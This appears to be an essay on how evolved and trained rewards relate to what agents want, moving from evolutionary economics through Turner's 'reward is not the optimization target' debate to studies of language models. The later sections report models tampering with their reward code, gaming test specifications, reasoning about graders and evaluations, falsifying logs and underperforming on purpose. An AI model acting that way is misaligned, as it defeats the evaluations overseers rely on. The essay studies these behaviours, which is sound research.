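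They offer this as a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, in which individuals whose wants led them to have more offspring came to dominate the population. Nature's "knowledge" stands for regularities that lasted long enough to affect which genes spread, such as fatty food being a good source of energy. The individual knows local and temporary facts, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

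Selection could combine the two kinds of information in several ways. If individuals were born knowing what their ancestors' history had established, they could want only offspring and work out the rest. Rayo and Robson think this is unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's health. Instead, people with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. At the other extreme, selection could give an animal a fixed response to every possible local situation, making it an automaton. But the list of situations would be immense, and Rayo and Robson suspect that an intelligent animal does better by drawing its own conclusions.

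What remains is an individual that lacks the ancestral information and has wants that don't change with local conditions. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions about how actions affect fitness, this individual will still make the best possible choice if its utility is

U = y + α(x, s)

Here y is fitness, x is the action, and s is the ancestral information. The term α(x, s) is how much the individual likes or dislikes the action itself, apart from the effect it expects the action to have on fitness.

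We can illustrate this by adding numbers to an example about effort from Rayo and Robson's slides on the model. Suppose a forager spends x hours looking for food. Each hour adds σ to fitness, where σ depends on the season, and the effort reduces fitness by x²/2 in total, so fitness is y = σx − x²/2. The best number of hours equals the best estimate of σ. Suppose the estimate from ancestral experience is 6, the estimate from this season's signs is 2, and the two deserve equal weight. The best estimate is then 4, so the forager should spend four hours.

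A forager who wanted only fitness would rely on the local signs alone and stop after two hours. In this case the formula gives an extra liking for foraging of α = 6x − x²/2, so the forager maximizes (2x − x²/2) + (6x − x²/2) = 8x − x², which is highest at x = 4. If the next season's signs suggest that σ is 8, a forager with the same liking maximizes 14x − x², which is highest at x = 7, halfway between 6 and 8. The forager responds correctly to each season even though the liking never changes.

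In the poor season, the forager believes it is sacrificing fitness by foraging for four hours instead of two. It expects a fitness of 2 × 4 − 8 = 0 from four hours and 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 from two. Under the better estimate of σ, four hours produce 8 and two hours only 6. The forager therefore has more offspring on average, even though it expected to have fewer and chose the longer hours because it values foraging. I think this is the most useful result in the model, because it shows how wanting something other than fitness can serve fitness better than wanting fitness would.

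The formula still includes fitness among the things the individual wants, but most animals presumably don't want fitness. Rayo and Robson note that the formula can be rewritten without it, since fitness is a result of the action and the state of the world. In Robson and Robalino's version, an individual decides which foods to look for and where, and its utility depends only on how much of each food it gets. Its inherited tastes reflect the value of a varied diet, and the individual supplies the knowledge of where each food grows.

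### Wants that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their agent has evidence about its situation but interprets it badly, because it has to use the same rule in every situation to turn evidence into beliefs. Its wants make up for its mistaken beliefs.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped likings instead of improving beliefs because likings are much easier to adjust. If some ancestors liked carrots a little more than others did, selection could favour the liking that worked best, however complicated the effects of vitamin A. Building knowledge of those effects into a brain would take trial and error over a vastly larger range of possibilities. They compare nutrition with grammar, which people seem to have some inborn knowledge of. Basic grammar can be described in a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary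 knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

In one of their examples, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and it observes p exactly. If it rejects, its probability of success is always 1/3, but it doesn't know this. It receives a random number between 0 and 1 and mistakes that number for the probability.

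An agent that wants only success accepts whenever p is higher than the random number. When the two are equal, p averages 1/2, which is better than 1/3, so the agent should lean toward accepting. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best correction is to give accepting its own utility of 1/3, where success is worth 1. The agent is then undecided when p is 1/3 below the random number, and in those cases p averages 1/3.

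The correction raises the agent's overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew the true probability of 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the want makes up a little less than half of the loss caused by the mistaken belief.

In this model, the strength of a want depends on how badly the agent would misjudge close decisions without it, not on how much the wanted thing contributes to reproduction. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is. By contrast, the urge to blink is so strong that people can resist it for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

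These models show that selection *could* favour wanting food for its own sake, but not that it did so for these reasons. They assume that selection finds the best available utility function, so Okasha's doubts about whether selection maximizes fitness apply here too. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that taking these seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Rayo and Robson allow that we may have fixed wants and imperfect information by historical accident, though they argue that there would then have been no selection pressure to change this.

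Another, simpler explanation is historical. Animals needed to eat long before any of them could think about descendants, so hunger came first. By the time our ancestors could think that far ahead, they already had wants that kept them fed, mated and attentive to their young, and also wanting descendants might have added little. The models are compatible with this explanation and help explain why the older wants stayed useful after reasoning evolved.

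### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this question by simulating agents that learn by reinforcement. Each agent learned throughout its life from a reward function built in from the start, comparable to an animal's inborn pleasures and pains. The experimenters scored fitness separately, and the agent never received that score. They tried thousands of reward functions and recorded how much fitness agents achieved with each.

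In the first environment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary from one lifetime to the next. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after the agent drinks, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

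Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best one penalised thirst. A hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. Other reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that agents drank too often and ate too little.

An agent rewarded only for eating could learn that water makes eating possible, but it would have to learn this again in every lifetime. A built-in dislike of thirst makes that unnecessary, though the agent still has to learn where the water is, because the location changes. Built-in wants and learning divide the work in the same way in the economists' models, although nobody designed the winning reward function to produce this division.

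A longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), adds behaviour that we might call play. The food is in two boxes and escapes once a box is fully open, so the agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hungry agents less when they opened a box, even an empty one. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives moving between empty boxes and opening them, so when food appeared, they had already learned how to reach it. Agents with the best fitness-based reward function only began learning this then, and mostly ended up staying near a single box.

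The clearest numbers come from a third environment, which has three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The agent can see a worm only when it reaches the end of that corridor. Each worm eaten adds one to the agent's fitness, and a life lasts 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that combine a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, which the agent gets for taking an action it has not recently taken in that place.

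| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the best reward function ate over 370 times as many worms as the agent rewarded only for eating worms, which did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

Much of this margin comes from a defect in how the agent plans. It assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, so it expects worms where it has eaten before. When it is rewarded only for eating, it gets stuck. The reward for novelty keeps it moving even though its expectations are still wrong, much as a liking compensates for a mistaken belief in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

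The best reward function also could not have done worse than the fitness-based ones, because those were among the candidates. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a simple reward for fitness would eventually be good enough for an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. Real animals have none of these, but how much they gain from rewards for other things will depend on how limited they are.

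The experiments above used a systematic search in place of evolution. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) instead let reward functions evolve in a simulated population whose members eat, age, reproduce and die. Each newborn inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes. The rewards started at random values, and a positive reward for food evolved, as expected. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The positive group surprised Kanagawa and Doya, because an agent rewarded for movement itself can waste energy. Selection evidently doesn't always produce the reward function that a designer would choose.

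Ackley and Littman (1991) also combined evolution with learning in an earlier simulation, and described how one population succeeded and eventually died out. According to Singh and colleagues, that simulation evolved *secondary* reward signals directly. An animal normally learns these signals because they predict something it already finds rewarding.

None of these simulations shows that the agents value what their reward functions reward. The CoinRun agent received reward only for coins but learned to run to the right. An animal's values could therefore diverge from fitness at two points, first when selection shapes its inborn rewards and again when the animal learns from them.

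### When conditions change

Animals keep wanting things that usually raised fitness even after those things stop raising it. For example, when famine was common, eating sweet and fatty food whenever it was available was usually a good policy. Such food is now cheap and available all the time, and people still want it.

Modern conditions don't explain all such temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can favour wants that depend on what is in view, such as a desire for cashews that is stronger when they are on the table than when they are in the pantry. Our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was too dangerous, but several good years told them little about whether the next would bring famine. It therefore helped them to rely more on their own judgment when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat food in front of them. When someone finishes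 a bowl of cashews and regrets it, both the want and the regret may be working as they did in the past.

Contraception is better evidence about what people value, because people use it to have sex without reproducing. If they wanted sex only as a means to children, they should lose interest in it when they use contraception. They don't, so sex is not merely a means to children. Couples who use contraception may still want children and love the ones they have. Their behavior only counts against the idea that people ultimately want everything else for the sake of having descendants.

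Falling fertility supports a similar conclusion, though less directly. Rayo and Robson cite the *demographic transition*, in which incomes rose and fertility fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods. In many countries, couples now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady without immigration. If people wanted descendants above all, we would expect them to spend at least some of their new wealth on having more children.

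Counting births can mislead, though. Parents with fewer children can invest more in each, and if those children had larger families, a small family could leave more descendants in the long run. Rayo and Robson define offspring in their model as adjusted for quality, and they call the demographic transition only prima facie evidence. We also can't judge from low fertility whether humans are a success or a failure in evolutionary terms, since there are more than eight billion of us.

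A want that misfires is different from one that selection has not yet had time to alter. A want misfires when it leads to behaviour that no longer has the effect that made the want spread. Whether selection will change it depends on whether the misfire reduces the number of descendants people have, and on whether people inherit differences in the want. A taste for sugar that causes disease at seventy may be a serious misfire to a doctor but have little effect on how many children someone raises, so selection might never change it.

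A desire for sex that no longer leads to children is different, because it directly affects the number of births. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would have had children whether or not they had specifically wanted them. Also longing for babies made less difference to how many children they had, so selection for that longing was weaker. Contraception separates the two wants, much as moving the coin separated "get the coin" from "go right". If differences in the longing are partly inherited, people who have more of it should now leave more descendants.

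Natural selection would take a long time to spread a direct desire for children. Suppose 1% of people have a longing for babies that all their children inherit, and that it gives them 10% more surviving children than everyone else. The ratio of people with the longing to people without it then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since 1960, or for two or three generations, and after three generations the share with the longing would have risen from 1% to only about 1.3%. The longing would take about 48 generations, more than a thousand years, to reach half the population.

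Even then, people might not want to spread their genes. Selection would favour any inherited tendency that led to more births, and a fondness for babies or a dislike of taking pills could do that just as well.

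## Why might reward shape an agent that does not want reward?

Natural selection equips animals with inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, and animals learn from them throughout their lives. We can explain why these rewards evolved without knowing what an animal comes to want by learning from them. The same problem arises when engineers train AI models with reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this training need not produce a model that wants reward, though many people assume it must. The argument applies at least to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and have no built-in planning step.

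### Turner's argument

Turner's main example is someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then works out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a process researchers call *credit assignment*, and makes them more likely in similar situations, even if the diner never thought about reward. They might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the habit of biting into a slice that is close to the mouth.

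The argument behind the example has three premises. First, reward is used only in the update that follows an action, as in the REINFORCE formula, where it multiplies a change to the policy. Second, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action. Third, while an agent is doing a task, those computations are mostly about the task. Turner concludes that the agent will come to care about features of the task, such as pizza or friends, and not mainly about reward.

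The second premise needs qualifying. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, then corrected this in November 2022 because training can also create new computations. An image classifier starts out as random noise and still learns to classify images. He still thinks updates mostly extend what a network already does. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

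The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a guess about what goes on inside a network. Turner admits that he isn't certain his English descriptions of updates are legitimate. Even if training does make agents care about features of the task, those may not be the features the designers had in mind. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to move right rather than to get coins.

Suppose the robot that learned to put rubbish in a bin now discovers how its trainer's reward button works. Turner asks why it would seize the button, since learning how the button works doesn't make the robot want it pressed. The robot may even avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would make it care about pressing and put away less rubbish. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, adds that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing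 its values. That motive would be worrying, but it is different from wanting reward.

The argument allows for agents that want reward. If the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and the diner would have come to care a little more about reward. What an agent learns to want therefore depends on what it thinks about during training.

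In the pizza case, a reward optimizer in Turner's sense would choose the reward for eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. His definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere. An agent could also value reward for its own sake but fail to meet the definition because it cares more about other things. Turner expects that intelligent agents will value reward this way, but fairly weakly.

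### Three claims about reward

In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), Turner separates three claims that readers had treated as one.

He first denies that reward is by definition the agent's goal. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and some readers objected that an agent that doesn't maximize reward isn't a reinforcement learning agent. Much of this dispute comes from the word "agent", which can mean either the training algorithm or the policy it produces. The algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward, but it doesn't follow that the policy chooses its actions by estimating how much reward they will bring.

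Turner also claims that reward functions, in realistic settings, don't represent goals. Engineers often give extra reward for partial progress, which is called *reward shaping*. For example, an engineer might give the rubbish robot one point for picking up a can and another for dropping it in the bin. If points measured how good things are, picking up the same can ten times and dropping it on the floor each time would be five times as good as putting it away once, which no engineer believes. The first point is meant to get the robot started, so Turner prefers to think of reward as a schedule of reinforcement. His claim is less convincing for a game like chess, where a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing describes quite well what the designers want. Some AI researchers also consider this a dispute about words, since they called reward an "objective" while agreeing with Turner about what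 it does to a network.

His remaining claim is a prediction that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. If they did, we would have to look to how they were trained for the reason, because the definition of reinforcement learning would not explain it.

### When reward and the task come apart

Turner argues that training need not favour agents that aim at reward, even though it keeps whatever earns more reward. Turner points to evolution and also gives a version of the underdetermination argument, which is that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it.

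This reply works only if reward in training always matches how well the model does the task, and in practice there are usually mismatches. Human graders make mistakes and have tastes, so a model that works out which answer the grader will like best can often score slightly higher than one that just tries to give the best answer. Critics raised this point in response to Turner's first essay, and it is serious because small advantages add up. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 5% more reward than the others. If shares grow as they do under natural selection, the odds of such reasoning rise by a factor of 1.05 each round, and it appears in half of all attempts after about 95 rounds.

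Other things may not be equal, because reasoning about the grader takes time and can go wrong, and some training methods penalize policies for reasons unrelated to reward. Turner puts more weight on the fact that agents learn only from what they try. Proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms reach the best possible policy assume that the agent eventually tries everything or already has a complete model of its environment.

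Turner illustrates this with *value iteration*, an algorithm that passes the value of each outcome back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world brings a reward of 1,000, the journey takes 20 steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The algorithm then assigns a value of about 122 to setting off from home. If nothing closer is worth that much, the agent goes. Real people don't work like this, because they never try every drug, and an AI that tried every possible action would quickly destroy itself.

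An agent might also deliberately avoid certain experiences. In another of Turner's examples, an agent has learned to collect raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and could now collect a blueberry for a reward of 100. The policy gradient's expected push toward the blueberry, p × (r − r̄), is small if the agent rarely chooses it. The push is 0.98 at a probability of 1% and about 0.0001 at one in a million. At the lower probability, the agent would probably not pick any blueberries in 100,000 attempts. An agent that cared about raspberries and understood its own training could keep the probability that low, much as people refuse a highly addictive drug because they foresee what it would do to them.

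Critics answered that an agent able to predict all this could also predict the reward of 100 and would seek it. That depends on whether the agent plans by predicted reward or by what it already likes. In any case, deliberate avoidance works best against rare temptations that are easy to recognize. A grader's small everyday biases affect almost every answer, so a model can't avoid them.

### Agents that plan

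AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, looks like a counterexample to Turner's argument. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. A neural network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and the program favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Gwern argues that a system like this does optimize reward. If the search went on long enough, it would reach the ends of games, where the rules determine the reward, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. Such Go programs also give up territory when they are ahead if doing so makes a win more likely, because a narrow win brings the same reward as a wide one.

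Turner replied that combining search with a learned estimate doesn't show that the system cares about the reward signal. The system might instead be after something that has accompanied reward, such as winning. He agreed that reward would be the target if most of the program's strength came from searching directly on reward. AlphaZero's play in Go can't settle this disagreement. Its willingness to give up territory shows that it isn't after territory, but within a game, winning and earning the reward always happen together.

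If the rubbish robot plans ahead, it could use reward in two ways. Tidying would bring a reward of 1, and seizing the button would bring 10. If the robot scores each plan by the reward it expects to receive, it seizes the button. If it instead scores the future it imagines with its current reward *function*, which gives one point if the can ends up in the bin, seizing the button scores 0 and the robot tidies. The robot uses reward to plan in both cases, but it seeks the reward signal only in the first.

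*Wireheading* means getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a 2011 paper in which Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent increase the reward it observes. But these agents are designed to maximize observed reward, so the result shows how a reward optimizer would behave and doesn't show whether training would produce one.

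Most agents outside board games can't look up the reward for an imagined future. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes considers planning agents that learn about rewards only by receiving them. They must plan using learned estimates of how good things are, which Byrnes treats as the agent's desires. He compares the learning rule to a demon that edits these desires whenever a reward is higher or lower than expected. Together, the agent and the learning rule maximize reward, but the agent itself tries to bring about whatever it currently finds desirable, which is generally something other than the reward signal.

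An agent that understood its own reward signal could come to want that signal too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares only about reward. If either develops, he expects the weak one, because food, friends and much else will also be on the agent's mind when a reward arrives and will get some of the credit.

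An agent may also learn about the reward signal too late for the signal to get much credit. A child learns that candy is rewarding long before learning anything about neurons. Suppose candy brings a reward of 1, and each piece closes half of the gap between that reward and what the child expected. After five pieces, the child expects about 0.97. The child then hears about the brain signal that accompanies candy, and thinks about both the candy and the signal while eating a sixth piece. Only about 0.03 of the reward is still unexpected. If the candy and the signal each gain half of that, the signal ends up with a desirability of about 0.016, which stops growing because the child now fully expects the reward. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*, and Byrnes calls it "finders keepers".

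Blocking protects an agent from wireheading only while something other than reward predicts reward well. If a grader's verdicts often differ from how well the agent did the task, thoughts about the task predict only part of the reward. The agent could then come to value thoughts about the grader's verdict, because they predict the rest.

Gwern has a further objection, which applies even to REINFORCE. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. One usually gives a reward, the other usually doesn't, and they occasionally swap. If the left lever is better at first, a simple network without memory learns to pull it. After a swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its parameters. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn to do better. After a few failures it switches levers, even though its parameters stay fixed.

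To see what such a network has to learn, suppose the good lever gives a reward nine times in ten and the bad one once in ten, with a 1% chance that the levers swap roles before each pull. A perfect reasoner that began sure it had the good lever would put the chance that it now had the bad one at 48% after two failures in a row and 89% after three, so it would switch after the third. Training with REINFORCE can produce a network that behaves roughly this way, although REINFORCE itself does no such reasoning.

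We therefore can't infer what a policy aims at from the kind of algorithm that trained it. It is less clear whether the network with a memory wants reward, since it may use past rewards only as evidence about which lever is right. Language models usually don't see their reward while they work, but a coding model sees something very close to it if it can run the tests that will decide its reward.

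### Models that have read about reward

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that there is no better reason to expect an agent early in training to think about reward than to expect it to care about blue walls. An agent that puts away rubbish in a blue room could in principle do so to end up facing a blue wall, and training would then strengthen its interest in blue walls, but nobody takes this possibility seriously. He assumed that reward-seeking would have to start early to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward. People, similarly, come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

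Turner drops this argument in a later essay, because pretraining can give language models thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may also have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward from their training text, and may act it out. Giving a model priorities has also proved easier than he expected, so he thinks someone could probably deliberately train one to put reward first.

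This concession matters because, in the earlier arithmetic, reasoning about the grader that starts at 0% of attempts stays at 0%, however much reward it would earn. Pretraining can raise the starting share to 1%, or perhaps much more. But under the same rule, the share grows only if such reasoning earns more reward than the alternatives, so a model can know a lot about reward and still not learn to pursue it.

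Varied training might give reward-seeking another advantage. If ten kinds of task are equally common, a motive that applies to only one of them, such as a love of solving mazes, gets strengthened in at most a tenth of the updates, while an interest in reward could help with all ten. Turner raised this possibility in 2022 and replied that varied training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them.

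The tasks share more than reward. In each, someone has asked for something, and a model could learn to want to do as asked, to please the person, or to finish whatever it takes "the task" to be. But these motives are closer to wanting reward than a fondness for sonnets is. One commenter on Turner's later essay suggests that OpenAI's o3 does in some sense want to solve the task. The commenter adds that what the model treats as "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the code that tests its work.

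### Reward optimization and specification gaming

People kept asking Turner whether language models had proved him wrong, since they seem to "reward hack" a lot. He replies that the phrase covers two things. In *reward optimization*, an AI tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program that was supposed to compute them. Turner thinks researchers have so far seen almost entirely specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

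Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter mentions a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another considers the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. On this view, the classification depends on where the AI intervenes in the chain from the world, through the evidence about it, to the calculation of the reward.

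But knowing where an AI intervenes doesn't tell us why. A model that wanted only reward but couldn't reach the program that calculates it would have to game the tests to get it. Turner accepts that different motives can lead to identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning may not show which motive it has. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating something it read about AIs. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

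Turner's two categories also leave out a common possibility. A model may predict what the grader will check and act on that prediction, without caring about any stored number. This counts as *reward-seeking*, which is behaviour that depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end or as a means to something else. Some of what Turner calls specification gaming is probably reward-seeking, and some may be a shortcut the model learned without thinking about the grader.

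Several commenters doubted that it matters whether an AI "truly" wants reward. One pointed out that specification gaming causes much the same trouble, and that a model in use may have no reward signal to overwrite. Others replied that if developers were confident that a model wanted the signal itself, securing the program that calculates it would become much more important. Future models may also keep learning while in use, and would then have a signal to overwrite.

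Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show that when a trained system can either do the task or get more reward, but not both, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. This behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

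To refute a second prediction, about the cause, researchers would have to meet all of these conditions and also show that the model wasn't just acting out a stereotype about AI. They could, for instance, repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, or remove the stereotype with a method that others had shown to be reliable.

These conditions make Turner's claim testable, but the last condition of the first prediction is stricter than his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. Suppose a model chose a high-scoring fake over real work nine times out of ten but never touched the program that calculates its score. It would seem to be a reward optimizer by that definition, yet Turner could argue that it was only gaming the specification and that his prediction still held.

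### Reward in the brain

Turner uses people as evidence that agents can learn from reward without mainly wanting it. Critics reply that human brains do much more than reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning explains our fear of death or our hopes for our children poorly. Brains are still an informative case, because they learn from something like reward and people plainly value things. But it is hard to say what in the brain corresponds to the reward signal.

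One candidate is the chemical dopamine. In one type of experiment, a monkey gets a drop of juice shortly after a light comes on. At first, its dopamine cells fire when the juice arrives. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the cells fire at the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their activity drops below its usual level. The cells seem to signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward and what the animal expected. If the juice is worth 1, the error when the juice is due is 1 if it comes as a complete surprise, 0 if it comes as expected, and −1 if the monkey expected it but it doesn't come.

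People don't seem to want this signal for its own sake. If they did, they would want to forget that dinner was coming so that it would surprise them. But the signal is a prediction error, which is more like reward minus a baseline than reward itself, so people might still want reward in some other sense.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a current by pressing a bar. The rats pressed it repeatedly, and in later experiments some chose the current over food they needed. Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment. A rat that gives up food for the current also resembles a reward optimizer, because it gets the reward without eating.

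However, a rat doesn't know that it has a reward system. Pressing the bar delivered the current, which made the rat more likely to press again. The experiment shows that an animal with direct access to its own reward can become attached to whatever delivers it, but not that learning from ordinary food makes an animal look for such access. Turner accepts that an AI that happened to hit its reward button early in training might learn to keep hitting it. He recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

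The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting something and liking it can occur separately. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine don't seek food, and they starve unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips when given sugar water, as other rats do, which suggests that they enjoy it. Extra dopamine can make animals work harder for a treat without any sign that they like it more.

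Pleasure and the signals that drive learning and motivation are therefore probably different, and a person who lives for pleasure isn't a clear example of someone who wants a reward signal. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If he is right, most people care about pleasure, at least when eating pizza. But he also says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to prediction error.

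Berridge's distinction helps explain addiction, in which people often crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Many wish they didn't want it. Addiction shows that a chemical acting on the reward system can create a very strong want, but the want is for the drug or its effects. Few people with an addiction are trying to raise a signal in their brains.

It is harder to draw a conclusion from the many people who avoid such drugs. Turner thinks they don't want the drugs to change what they already value. One commenter on his later essay suspects they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. If so, someone who cared only about reward might refuse them too. The commenter also expects that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

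The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. In surveys, most people say they wouldn't plug in, apparently because they want their friends and achievements to be real. Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Many chose to stay, especially if their real life was unpleasant. So some of the reluctance to plug in is probably attachment to the life people already have.

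The surveys provide little evidence about the reward signal either way. Someone may refuse the machine because the thought of leaving their family hurts, even if life in the machine would bring far more reward. Byrnes's account predicts this. Past rewards have shaped which imagined futures seem desirable, and people choose the future that seems desirable now, whether or not it would bring the most reward later.

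In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a "puzzle of reward". Whatever serves as reward in people has to be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, but it is also supposed to be what people are ultimately trying to achieve. De Font Reaulx proposes that the signal only provides evidence about a basic value, and that the mind represents and pursues the value itself. On this view, someone who tampered with their own reward signal would be like a person in a cold room holding a match under the thermometer, which raises the reading without warming the room.

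## Do language models trained with reinforcement learning pursue reward?

If the grader approves exactly what the user wants, a coding model that wants to help the user writes the same programs as one that wants the grader's approval, so we can't tell them apart just by watching them in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give a reason to doubt that more varied training would separate the two kinds of model. Moving the coin helped correct the CoinRun agent because an agent that only ran right then missed some reward. But a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards earns full reward on every new task, so training has nothing to correct. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They try to tell the two kinds apart by changing what a model believes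 about its grader.

Earlier work looked for a more blatant sign of wanting reward: interference with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. By Turner's count it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. The experiment suggests that gaming tasks seldom led a 2024 model to tamper with its reward. It is weaker evidence about whether the model wanted reward, because a model that wants the grader's approval can usually get it by producing work that the grader rates highly, without editing any code.

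### What models write about their graders

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out a readable chain of thought before they answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares o3's chains of thought from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning. This training aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During it, o3 wrote more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, even when the task gave no such information. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming*, by analogy with a tabletop game player who acts on knowledge from outside the game.

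During a stretch of training that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the chains of thought stayed about the same length. Incentives did matter in a quiz whose score could block the model's deployment. As training went on, the model wrote more about being evaluated when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

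Some of this reasoning is direct. In one task, the model had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had submitted privately, and it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". But a model can think about its grader without acting to satisfy it. In the survey task, reasoning about oversight and reward increased over training, while the rate of misaligned answers ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that the chain of thought doesn't directly show why the model misbehaved in such cases.

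Safety training had very uneven effects. The table compares o3 at the end of the abilities training with the version OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

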